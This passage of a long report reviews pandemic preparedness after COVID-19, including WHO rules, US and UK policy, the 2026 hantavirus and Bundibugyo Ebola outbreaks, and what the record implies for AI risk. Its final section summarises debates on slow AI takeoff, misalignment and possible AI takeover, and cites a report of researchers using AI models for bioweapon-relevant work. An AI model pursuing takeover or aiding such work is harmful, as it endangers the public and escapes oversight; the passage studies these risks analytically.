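Private help could also end early. In June 2021, donors redirected grants they had promised to VaccinateCA because they thought the vaccine shortage was over. VaccinateCA then laid off its staff about two months sooner than planned.

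### What lasted

Fast Grants stopped taking applications, but other funders copied it, including Impetus Grants, which pays for research on aging. Lang (2024) writes in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* that his own program made 250 grants in three years. In 2021 Collison and Hsu helped found the Arc Institute in California, which funds scientists for eight years at a time so they don't have to keep applying for grants. Britain's main public research funder closed its general COVID-19 call in December 2020 but kept a fast-track scheme for urgent proposals, according to UKRI (2023).

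The data projects did not last as long. Campus Technology's *Johns Hopkins Now Compiling U.S. COVID Testing Data* (2021) reports that Johns Hopkins University took over the COVID Tracking Project's testing figures in March 2021. The university stopped collecting new data two years later.

By April 2023, RECOVERY had enrolled more than 48,000 people and produced 13 results that changed medical practice, by Buccheri and colleagues' count. It has since begun testing treatments for influenza and other kinds of pneumonia.

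## Preparedness reform since the pandemic

Most private efforts ended with the emergency. Governments can pass laws and fund agencies for decades, and after 2020 many promised lasting reforms. A fair test of those promises is how much funding, legislation, standing capacity (trained staff, laboratories and factories ready to act) and regular rehearsal remained in late 2026, when few voters were still thinking about the virus.

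### International rules

Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report dangerous outbreaks, and WHO can declare an international emergency. WHO's members amended the rules in 2024, adding a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. As South Centre (2025) explains, amendments bind every member that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. The United States objected in July 2025, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025), and a few other countries did too.

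This reform is legally adequate, but it would probably have changed little in 2020, because most governments waited to act even after WHO declared an emergency that January.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, is more ambitious. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But members left the details to an annex, and no country can sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, so it does not yet bind anyone.

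Negotiators failed to finish the annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement by May 2026 and gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). African countries want samples and data to stay with the countries or regions that supply them. Under their proposal, a company would have to accept a data agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union has proposed a different model, and the two sides disagree about where to keep the data and when a company's obligations should begin.

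Both sides have good reasons. A country that publishes a sequence has nothing left to bargain with, and after the vaccine shortages of 2021, poor countries have little cause to trust a promise of doses later. But negotiating a contract could easily take longer than the two days Moderna needed to design its vaccine. At $500 billion a month, each day of delay in a pandemic costs the world about $17 billion. Companies could avoid most of that delay by signing contracts before an outbreak, which is a reason to finish the annex soon.

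In November 2026 the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Members still aim to adopt the annex in May 2027.

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, and CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives WHO's handling of COVID-19 as one reason. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that the country had supplied about 20% of WHO's operational budget and left $278 million unpaid. WHO deserved some of the criticism because it took more than a year to accept that airborne spread was important. But by leaving, the US government gave up its vote on how to reform the organization.

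The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, pays for laboratories, surveillance and training in poorer countries. By the end of 2024 it had awarded $885 million. WHO and the World Bank had estimated that the world needed an extra $10.5 billion in international funding every year. Meanwhile, development aid has fallen to levels not seen since 2009, according to GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). (GPMB is the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group that WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018.)

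### American money and staff

In March 2021 President Biden asked Congress for $30 billion over four years to prepare for future pandemics. Over the following months negotiators cut the sum to a small fraction of that, and the spending law that passed in August 2022 contained none of it.

The request was about as large as Operation Warp Speed's budget. If there was a 20% chance of another pandemic as costly as COVID-19 over the next two decades, the expected loss to the United States was $3.2 trillion, based on Cutler and Summers's estimate that COVID-19 cost the country $16 trillion. The plan would have paid for itself if it reduced that expected loss by 1%.

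Congress created a permanent White House pandemic office, which opened in 2023. The second Trump administration left it almost empty in 2025, and Gerald Parker, the adviser responsible for its work, resigned that July. The Obama administration had earlier set up a White House global health security team after the West African Ebola epidemic, but the first Trump administration merged it into another team in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19.

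The biggest reversal was in vaccine policy. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, months after it had cancelled Moderna's contract for a bird flu vaccine. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections. He was right that protection against infection faded quickly, but protection against severe illness lasted longer and saved millions of lives. The main advantage of mRNA for preparedness, though, is that vaccines can be made quickly. The department put a similar sum into vaccines made from whole, chemically killed viruses, which may give broader protection but take longer to make because manufacturers have to grow the virus first.

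The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued for a broader change of course in a City Journal essay written with his deputy, Matthew Memoli, who had suggested human challenge trials to Fauci's staff in 2020. They want to stop looking for viruses that might cause a future pandemic and instead study the ones that already make people ill. Faust and Rasmussen (2025), in *A rebuttal to NIH leadership's screed against pandemic preparedness*, call the essay poorly reasoned.

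The history of the COVID-19 vaccines partly supports both those who want to prepare for known diseases and those who want to prepare for unknown ones. Research on MERS helped scientists design the vaccines, but companies also needed a technology they could adapt to a new virus.

### Limits on dangerous research

Some scientists alter viruses to learn which changes would make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope to recognize a dangerous strain early, while critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory. Nobody has shown whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident, but the possibility strengthened the case for tighter rules on this research.

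American policy on "gain-of-function" research has changed repeatedly. The government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in 2014, and resumed in 2017 with a special review. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran and paused it elsewhere. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the broader policy, and 90 days to revise the rules for screening purchases of synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to build a virus.

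Officials missed both deadlines. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer, including some on tuberculosis, while scientists waited to learn which experiments the government considered dangerous. The pause may have prevented some risky work, but the unfinished policy gives researchers little guidance for planning their work and DNA suppliers little guidance for training their staff. It also does little about private laboratories that take no federal money.

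### Britain's answers to its Inquiry

Britain has done better at rehearsing for a pandemic. In the autumn of 2025 it held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus nine years earlier. The scenario was an outbreak of an enterovirus, the group of viruses that includes polio. Officials practiced containing the outbreak, which Cygnus had left out, as well as coping with it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended holding such an exercise at least every three years, so the next is due by 2028. By then, ministers may have changed and the budget may be tighter.

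The Inquiry also asks governments to reply to each of its reports within six months. Ministers met that deadline for the vaccine report in October 2026, and their reply to the testing report is due in May 2027. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks what the government has done. Officials redesigned the dashboard in November 2026. It makes disputes like the one over the Cygnus recommendations easier to settle, although the government is still assessing its own work.

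Britain's record on standing vaccine capacity is mixed. Under a ten-year deal with the government, Moderna has opened a factory in Oxfordshire that could make up to 250 million doses a year in a pandemic. But in 2022 the government sold its own unfinished vaccine manufacturing center, so the country now depends more heavily on one company's technology.

### Two outbreaks in May 2026

On 2 May 2026, Britain told WHO about a cluster of severe respiratory illness on the *MV Hondius*, a Dutch cruise ship in the Atlantic. WHO's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship* (2026) reports that within days, laboratories in three countries confirmed Andes virus, a hantavirus that can spread between people. In a 2018 outbreak in Argentina, each patient at first infected about two others. Symptoms can take up to 42 days to appear, so passengers from 23 countries could have carried the virus home without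 knowing.

Health officials traced contacts in 33 countries and territories during the Andes hantavirus outbreak, and 317 people at high risk completed quarantine, according to WHO (2026). The outbreak ended with 13 cases and three deaths, according to CIDRAP's *International public health response helped contain Andes hantavirus outbreak*. This was a success for the health regulations, but a fairly easy test, because most of the people exposed were on a passenger list.

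Two weeks later the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak. By 2 December it had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). It is already the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. Xinhua's *Ebola outbreak tops 12,500 cases as response sees mixed progress* (2026) reports that after 28 weeks the outbreak had caused 1.5 times as many cases and deaths as the West African epidemic had at the same stage.

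The presumed first patient, a nurse in the city of Bunia, fell ill on 24 April, according to Insurance Journal (*Ebola's Silent Spread in Congo Exposes Surveillance Gaps*, 2026). But there were more than 600 suspected cases within days of the declaration, and disease experts told Michigan Public that the virus might have been spreading for months (*U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak*, 2026). The virus is Bundibugyo, a rare Ebola species that standard field tests do not detect, so health workers had to send samples more than 600 miles to Kinshasa. DW reports that the first death happened in the community, not in a hospital, and that fighting had displaced many people.

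The effect of American aid cuts is disputed. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) closed its Congo mission in 2025. An aid expert told Michigan Public (2026) that this had badly weakened disease surveillance, while the State Department denied that the cuts had harmed the response. The Rift Valley Dispatch's *This Ebola Outbreak Is a Nightmare. Are Aid Cuts to Blame?* concludes that the main problem may be the loss of USAID's network of local partners, rather than a current lack of money. This is plausible, because building trust between a clinic and a village takes longer than sending money, which can arrive within weeks. But a rare virus in a war zone would have been hard to detect even with full funding, so nobody can say by how many weeks the cuts delayed detection.

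Once health officials recognized the Bundibugyo outbreak, the international response was fast. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that WHO declared an emergency 12 days after learning of the first cases, compared with 138 days in West Africa. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, which leads an effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new threat. CEPI had already set up networks of laboratories and trial sites, and the Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough vaccine material for the first trials.

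The world still missed the 100-day goal by a long way. Volunteers received the first trial doses after 80 days, compared with 65 days for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), the first test of whether such a vaccine prevents the disease began on 30 November, 199 days after the outbreak was declared. Pfizer and Moderna began their main trials 198 days after scientists published the coronavirus genome. Matching the pace of 2020 is an achievement in a region at war, for a vaccine with almost no paying customers, but the world's vaccine effort was no faster than it had been six years earlier.

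A lack of money was part of the reason. CEPI's vaccine program was $128 million short in August. Xinhua's *Ebola cases surpass 12,000 in DR Congo as outbreak remains acute* (2026) puts the cost of the next six months of the whole Ebola response at $1.58 billion, less than the US government promised Pfizer for its first 100 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine.

Ordinary public health work was the weakest part of the response. In the autumn of 2026, health workers followed up 79 to 84% of known contacts each week, below the 95% target, and they did not know about many others. If they list only half of a patient's contacts and follow 80% of those, they are monitoring only 40% of the people who might fall ill next. Nigeria and Kenya stopped their own outbreaks, which suggests that tracing works against this virus where teams can move safely.

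In May, days after the Ebola outbreak was declared, GPMB concluded that the world was "not safer from pandemics" than a decade before. Its best evidence was that mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, even though an mpox vaccine already existed. GPMB had an interest in finding problems because it was also arguing for a permanent body to do work like its own, but the mpox delay is hard to dismiss on those grounds.

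### Why preparedness decays

If the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% each year, a leader who serves for four years has about an 8% chance of facing one. The other 92% of the time, voters see the cost of preparation but not its benefit. Even successful preparation can look like waste, because few people will remember an outbreak that ended with 13 cases.

In a 2009 study of American disasters, the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation avoided about $15 of later damage.

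In 2006, when bird flu was in the news, California bought mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and 50 million N95 masks. In 2011, during a budget crisis, the state stopped paying to maintain them, saving about $6 million a year. Similarly, the federal government gave out most of the N95 masks in its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced them.

After COVID-19, attention also turned to blame. CIDRAP's *The pandemic debate the US isn't having* complains that a 2026 Senate hearing with Anthony Fauci repeated old arguments and barely discussed the next pandemic. Monitoring of pandemic preparedness is also insecure. The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) calls the current system fragmented, underfunded and largely self-reported, and the mandate of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB)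 ends this year.

Preparedness reforms do not always decay. South Korea's fast route for authorizing tests still worked five years after the MERS outbreak that prompted it. A legal power costs almost nothing to keep, unlike a stockpile of masks. But the White House pandemic office also had a basis in law, and it failed because a president could leave it unstaffed.

### Preparation without farsighted leaders

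Alex Tabarrok takes these incentives as given. In a paper he summarizes in *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he attributes the poor response to "myopic voters, bureaucratic gridlock, and fear of blame" and doubts that better leaders would have prevented it. He therefore looks for measures that need little money or attention once they are set up. The table lists his six proposals with an assessment of each.

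| Proposal | Why it might survive neglect | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater monitoring | It can detect a virus before anyone decides to look for it | A small budget every year |
| Prediction markets | Traders profit from noticing danger early, and prices are public | Officials who act on the price |
| A library of vaccines already through early trials | The designs and samples can wait in storage | Large trials once an outbreak begins |
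| Challenge trials planned in advance | Ethics boards and regulators can approve the plan early | A strain of the new virus and a safe dose |
| A Pandemic Trust Fund | The money is there before the crisis | Legislators who fill it and don't raid it |
| Temporary partnerships like Operation Warp Speed | No permanent agency has to survive between pandemics | A leader willing to start one quickly |

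Wastewater monitoring has the best record so far. Infected people shed genetic material from a virus whether or not they feel ill or take a test, so a laboratory can follow an outbreak by sampling sewage. The CDC began a national system in September 2020. It grew to cover well over a thousand sites for about $125 million a year, or less than 40 cents per American. Such a system would have been very useful in February 2020, when the US was barely testing anyone. In 2025, the White House proposed cutting its budget to $25 million. Wastewater monitoring works poorly in places without sewers, including much of eastern Congo.

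The Ebola outbreak strengthens the case for a vaccine library. Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but it had caused only two earlier outbreaks, so no company could expect to make money from a vaccine. If a candidate had already completed early safety trials, researchers could have started efficacy trials weeks or months sooner.

The case for prediction markets is weaker, because stock market investors had plenty of money at stake in February 2020 and still reacted late. A market specifically on the risk of a pandemic might have done better, but only if enough informed people traded in it and officials took notice.

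Tabarrok argued in September 2026 that AI makes preparedness reform more urgent. He cites an Anthropic report of five cases in which researchers used its models for work that could support the development of biological weapons, though he accepts that nobody knows whether the researchers meant to build any. AI can speed up vaccine design, but he points out that somebody still has to test, make and deliver the vaccine.

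His proposals still depend partly on politics, since legislators have to create the trust fund and pay for the library. But a government has to do the hard part only once, ideally while people still remember the last pandemic, and much of that chance has already passed for COVID-19.

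## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the nine cases, from the warnings of early 2020 to the reforms that followed the pandemic. The last column gives the loss from missing the better option or, for successes, the gain from taking it.

| Case | Better option | Known at the time? | Who took it | Who could block it | Who bore the cost of delay | Loss or gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
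| Early warnings | Act a week or more sooner | Yes by mid-March, arguable before | Taiwan | Heads of government | Older people, care home residents | Perhaps 10,000–30,000 deaths in England |
| Testing | Let many laboratories and companies make tests | Yes | South Korea, Germany | FDA, CDC | People infected by undetected cases | No good estimate |
| Masks and airborne spread | Suggest cloth masks and fresh air, and admit uncertainty | Mostly | Taiwan and the Czech Republic, for masks | WHO, CDC | The public, health workers | No good estimate |
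| Vaccine development | Pay for factories and doses before trial results | Yes | US, UK | Legislatures, finance ministries | People waiting for a dose, above all in poor countries | Gain: part of the 2.5–20 million lives vaccines saved |
| Challenge trials | Prepare a virus strain and a trial plan in spring 2020 | Yes | Britain, too late to help | Health agencies, companies, ethics boards | People waiting for a vaccine | About a month, at most three |
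| Authorization | Decide as fast as Britain, with early access for nursing homes | Yes | Britain, for speed | FDA | Nursing-home residents | A few hundred to 5,000 US deaths |
| Dose-sparing | Delay second doses and test half doses | A good bet, not a certainty | Britain and Canada, for the delay | FDA | People waiting for a first dose | About 10,000 US deaths |
| Fast research and volunteer data | Fund and run studies within days, publish missing data | Yes | Fast Grants, RECOVERY, VaccinateCA | Ethics boards and regulators, for trials | Patients, people looking for a dose | Gain: about a million lives from dexamethasone, perhaps a few hundred from VaccinateCA |
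| Preparedness reform | Pay for standing capacity | Yes | Britain, in part | Legislatures, presidents | Victims of the next pandemic | Unknown |

In most of these cases, at least one government took the better option in time, which suggests that modern civilization as a whole could have done better. The failures in those cases are evidence about the particular countries that failed.

However, no government had a challenge trial ready in 2020, tested half doses in time to ease the worst shortage, or paid for nearly enough vaccine factories. In each case, one country would have paid for something that helped all the others, so each government had a reason to wait for another to act. This is only part of the explanation, because the United States stood to lose so much that it would have gained far more than it spent even if no other country had contributed.

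### Yudkowsky's three causes

The cases that best test Yudkowsky's point about incentives are those in which an incentive changed and little else did. The FDA refused half doses of Moderna's vaccine when refusal carried little risk of blame, but accepted one-fifth doses of mpox vaccine, on similar evidence, once the shortage had become a scandal. Operation Warp Speed is another such case, because companies built factories early once the government paid them to.

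Both support Yudkowsky's view that people decide badly when they don't gain from deciding well. The same explanation fits challenge trials, authorization and preparedness spending.

Fear of blame explains the delays of March 2020 poorly, because leaders who let hospitals fill up could expect a great deal of blame. It doesn't explain much about the advice on masks either, since officials had little to gain from denying that masks worked. British regulators would also have faced blame for a harmful vaccine, yet they decided faster than American ones.

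Yudkowsky also argues that failures occur when people who know something cannot credibly pass it on. This best explains the error about airborne spread, where physicists could not persuade a committee that had no expert on the subject. It also fits February 2020, when officials could not easily tell good warnings from bad ones.

By the autumn, British leaders were getting clear warnings from their own advisers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. If infections were doubling every two weeks, they multiplied by nearly two and a half in those 18 days. The Inquiry also calls the threat from the Alpha variant entirely foreseeable.

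Yudkowsky considers traps that nobody can escape by acting alone the most important cause, but they explain the fewest cases. The stalled annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement fits, because a country that shares samples first loses its bargaining power. Research funding may also fit, though Fast Grants shows that a few people with money could bypass the usual system. Most of the other failures were not traps. Britain changed its vaccine schedule without waiting for any other country, and the FDA changed its rule on laboratory tests soon after laboratories formally asked. The pandemic is therefore better evidence that institutions are slow and badly motivated than that they are unable to change on their own.

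### Uncertainty and values

Scientific uncertainty excuses a lot of what officials did in January 2020 and some of what they said about masks. It does not explain why countries differed. British and American officials saw the same trial data, but Britain delayed second doses and the United States did not. Governments also spent billions on vaccines before anyone knew whether any would work. When an option is cheap and the possible benefit is large, uncertainty is usually a reason to try it or to run a trial.

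Disagreement about values matters most where restrictions did serious harm. People who agreed on every fact could still have disagreed about how long to close schools or whether to let volunteers risk their health. But whatever their values, people had no reason to want a faulty test kit or to leave 30 million doses of vaccine in storage.

The Covid Crisis Group goes further and argues that American political conflict was mainly a result of policy failure. The group consisted of 34 experts led by the historian Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission. It formed in 2021 to prepare for a similar commission on COVID-19, but the government never set one up, so the group published its own findings in *Lessons from the Covid War* (2023). According to CIDRAP's *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response*, the group found that Republican and Democratic states made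 similar choices about what to close and reopen. It thinks communities could have reopened sooner with practical tools and guidance.

By contrast, *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy* reports that states with Democratic governors had stricter policies in 2020. In a July 2020 poll it cites, 86% of Democrats but 48% of Republicans said they wore a mask every time they went out and might be near others. Both accounts could be right if states began with similar measures and then diverged. The timing of deaths fits this. States with Republican governors had lower death rates in the first months, and the relationship reversed in June and July. But the virus also reached New York early, so the reversal is weak evidence that policy failure caused the political conflict.

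### Weak administrative capacity

Zelikow (2023), in *How America Lost the COVID-19 War*, blames "a collective national incompetence in governance". In his view, the United States had unsurpassed scientific knowledge but met a 21st-century emergency with structures designed for 19th-century problems. His group interviewed nearly 300 people, and he concludes that Americans usually improvised as well as they could, but that the systems around them made success hard.

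This explains well the failure of the American test kit, which came from a small laboratory without set procedures, and the slow start to vaccination. It also fits British testing. It does not fit decisions in which an agency could have acted and chose not to, such as the FDA's refusal to delay second doses.

Capacity also varied greatly within governments. Britain ran the RECOVERY trial while its testing system was failing, and the United States ran Operation Warp Speed in the same year that its testing failed. Zelikow credits Warp Speed's success to advance purchases and to close management of manufacturing and distribution by a team of career officials, outside experts and political appointees, who improvised the effort late. If they could build that capacity in a few months, the lack of it elsewhere was partly a choice.

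Comparisons between countries give the diagnosis little support. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant association between infections and a general measure of government effectiveness. They point out that Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored poorly on preparedness and health care but had low adjusted rates of infection and death. But their figures for countries without good death records come largely from models, so Burundi is weak evidence.

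The American evidence is similar. *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* compared US states up to July 2022. States with better access to good health care had fewer deaths, but those with more public health staff or spending did not. Staffing and spending may not capture what Zelikow means by capacity, the ability to organize something new quickly. If so, critics may be able to recognize that capacity only by its results, and it would be circular to blame a government's failure on incompetence inferred from that failure.

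The group's membership is another reason for some caution. It included former officials from administrations of both parties, among them two former FDA commissioners, and they might find it easier to blame old structures than former colleagues.

### Trust and leadership

Low trust explains the public's behavior better than it explains officials' decisions. Public distrust could not have caused the CDC's test kit to fail or kept WHO from accepting airborne spread. But vaccination depends on people agreeing to it, and Hallett found that a lack of trust in authority contributed significantly to low uptake in some British communities.

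*Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found that higher social trust was associated with lower COVID-19 mortality. The trust data came from surveys conducted between 2002 and 2018, so pandemic deaths cannot have caused the low trust. Income inequality could still have contributed to both low trust and high mortality.

Trust can also slow a response. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic*, an early review of the research, describes a cross-national study in which people who trusted their government more saw the virus as less of a risk. The review suggests that governments of trusting societies may have relied longer on individual responsibility. In American counties where most people opposed precautions, higher social trust could be associated with lower compliance, presumably because people followed their neighbors.

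The bad behavior of some leaders does not fully explain the failures, because the same governments also had successes. The UK Inquiry describes a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the center of the British government, where the prime minister often sidelined the Cabinet, but that government also set up the Vaccine Taskforce. The Trump administration presided over both the testing failure and Warp Speed.

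In March 2020 all four UK governments were late to act, though they had different leaders and parties. In Wales the whole cabinet took part and mostly decided by consensus, but it was late again in October. In Scotland a small group of ministers held the power, and they acted quickly that autumn. Neither arrangement guaranteed a good decision.

In the United States, *Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies* found no association between a governor's party and the state's infection or death rates. But states where more people voted for Donald Trump in 2020 had worse outcomes, which suggests that residents' behavior mattered more than who governed them. Leaders probably mattered most when they gave a capable team money and authority, as they did for vaccines.

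### What the successes shared

Several successes had a single measurable goal. Warp Speed needed authorized doses, and RECOVERY counted deaths within 28 days. But an easily counted number can be the wrong target. England's testing program could count the rapid tests it gave out, but not how many people used them or stayed home as a result. American officials had a clear target for vaccinations by the end of 2020 but missed it, largely because the money for preparation came too late.

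Committing money before success was certain worked well for vaccines and badly for protective equipment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) describes shortages and billions wasted. The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026) reports that the Inquiry also criticized a fast track for offers from suppliers with contacts among ministers. Trials could expose a bad vaccine before the public received it, but protective equipment had no comparable check.

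Few people could veto the Vaccine Taskforce or the fast track for protective equipment, but the fast track led to bad decisions, so removing vetoes is not enough by itself. It helps if many people are free to try something and only a few can stop them. In American testing, the damage came from giving a few officials control over everyone else's attempts. South Korea avoided this by bringing in several manufacturers at once.

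It is also easier to solve a technical problem than to change how millions of people live. Vaccine design and drug trials succeeded, while isolation after a positive test failed. The American test kit is an exception, since it was a purely technical task for experts and still failed. Large changes in behavior could also succeed. The Inquiry found that Britain's "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at maximizing compliance in the first lockdown, although it may have discouraged some people from seeking medical help. People who stayed home protected themselves, whereas those who isolated after a positive test mostly protected others and often lost pay.

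None of the four conditions was enough by itself. Warp Speed, RECOVERY and South Korean testing all backed several attempts at once and had a reliable way to find out which ones worked. The American test kit effort lacked both. Britain bought protective equipment from many suppliers but did too little checking. Fast Grants is a partial exception, because it backed many projects without a good way to measure its own effect.

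### Limits of the comparison

With only nine cases, it is easy to find meaningless patterns. Suppose a feature is unrelated to success, and each case has a 50% chance of having it. It will still match the successes and failures in at least seven of the nine cases about 9% of the time. Someone who checks ten such features has about a 61% chance of finding at least one that fits that well. The pattern of several attempts and a reliable check makes sense for other reasons, but it came from these cases, so they cannot also confirm it.

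The cases aren't independent. Most come from Britain and the United States, and several involve the FDA, so readers could mistake one agency's caution for a general trait of institutions.

People also still argue about these cases. Preparations that worked quietly attract little attention, and so do risky decisions that turned out well. The UK Inquiry notes that all four UK governments took a risk in the second half of 2021. From that November to the following June, the UK recorded over 30,000 deaths of people with COVID-19, and the Inquiry says the consequences would have been disastrous if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants. By the ex ante standard, that decision belongs in the comparison, but few people remember it as a case.

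Better options look clearer once everybody knows which warnings were right. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, Hallett acknowledges that ministers had to decide under extreme pressure. Comparing countries partly guards against hindsight, because an option that another government took at the time must have been visible then. The comparison doesn't help with challenge trials or half doses, which nobody used in time.

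Most of the numbers also depend on models of what would have happened otherwise. Estimates of the lives vaccines saved differ about eightfold. The English estimates for an earlier lockdown and for delayed second doses both assume that people would have behaved in much the same way. UnHerd accuses the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality, and argues that the Inquiry's terms of reference and choice of witnesses made its conclusion predictable. If UnHerd is right, the case for an earlier lockdown loses some official support, but the findings on test kits, vaccine investment and stored doses are unaffected.

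## What the pandemic record implies for AI risk

Nine cases, most from two countries, are not enough to establish how governments will handle a different kind of danger. Writers on AI drew conclusions from the pandemic anyway, partly because they had little better evidence in 2020. Governments and AI companies have since built up a record on AI that can be compared with those early arguments.

### Krakovna's argument and Shah's replies

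In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna points out that the pandemic gave institutions chances to learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem was serious, and that most institutions wasted them. People who expect a slow takeoff often find it reassuring because they think societies should be able to use these same chances if powerful AI takes years to arrive, starting with what they learn from weaker systems.

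Krakovna expects experience with AI to carry over as poorly as experience with SARS did, because methods that control a weak system may fail on a stronger one. She also expects agreement about the danger to come late. In early March 2020, calling the virus overblown sounded prudent, while wanting to act early sounded panicky. With AI, sceptics can say after each advance that it still isn't real AI. In the discussion under her post, she imagines a robot in every home, where some owners would start to worry about more powerful systems and others would say that their robot had never tried to take over the world.

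She concluded that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve first. In a later review of the post, she noted that Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant partly because ministers did not want to cancel Christmas, and that Britain and Canada banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading at home. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and hoped that small AI disasters might give them similar practice. She also told a commenter that the pandemic had changed her view of AI risk only slightly.

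Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agreed that the pandemic response was poor but doubted that AI would lead to the same failures, partly because there may be more time to respond. Most institutions took about two months to act in early 2020, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if decisions about AI can take years.

Another reader thought the pandemic resembled a fast takeoff more than a slow one. Krakovna replied that the hurried response of 2020 is most relevant to an AI transition lasting months, and that for a slower one she would look at how well governments had prepared before 2020. Her distinction also weakens Shah's point about time, because governments had years to prepare and Britain still didn't fix problems identified in Exercise Cygnus. There may also be less time than Shah assumed, since the British government said in November 2026 that the most advanced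 models were improving much faster than anyone had expected.

Shah also argued that the causes of misalignment would stay much the same as AI systems became more powerful, even if the effects grew worse. He thought researchers could therefore study the problem early, whereas the pandemic brought new problems such as a worldwide shortage of masks. Krakovna thought anyone could have predicted the shortage. Another commenter objected that governments had failed at problems they already understood, and Shah conceded that this counted against his argument.

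Shah's best argument is that people can prevent a dangerous AI system by deciding not to build it. With new viruses, governments mostly try to limit the damage because nobody can stop them from appearing altogether. Shah thought that even if alignment turned out to be impossible, the world could agree not to build powerful AI. Mainly for that reason, he put the chance of extinction in a slow takeoff below 80%, and probably below 50%.

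If Shah is right, the closest parallel to not building a dangerous AI is not creating a dangerous virus, so lockdowns and test kits are the wrong part of the pandemic record to look at.

### Can governments restrict dangerous research?

Nate Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when he wrote *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). In it, he recalls telling people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI.

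A warning shot is a harmful event that shows a larger danger is real. COVID-19 was a warning shot for gain-of-function research, whether or not it began in a laboratory, because it showed how much harm an escaped virus could do. Soares thought that if governments would not ban that research after a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, they would not coordinate on AI either.

He expected the research ban to be much easier. Governments pay for many of the laboratories, and in his view hardly anyone wants the research except the few scientists who do it. AI companies, by contrast, have enormous sums at stake, and the danger from AI is harder to picture. Yet by 2022, he wrote, advocates of the ban had achieved "approximately nothing".

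Soares has some sympathy for the reply that advisers who understand these risks are still young and will have more influence later. But he thinks anyone who relies on this reply must explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, clarified the argument after some readers took it to mean that governments never do anything right. He explained that Soares thinks AI is a much harder problem than any that governments have solved. Before relying on them, Soares would want clear signs that somebody can get at least one government to perform better than any government has before. The pandemic was a rare chance to look for such signs. Bensinger still thought it worth trying to improve what governments do, as long as the plan for AI could succeed even if they did badly.

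Critics pointed to many cases where governments acted well. Governments helped fix the Y2K bug, a flaw in how computers stored dates, before it did much damage. The United States reorganized its security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds the 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. Americans already knew about Soviet science, but the launch made them take it seriously, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled.

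In a comment under Soares's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected more generally that COVID-19 is only one example. Governments are so large and varied that they can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. Even so, this gave him only about a 10% hope that they would act sensibly on AI.

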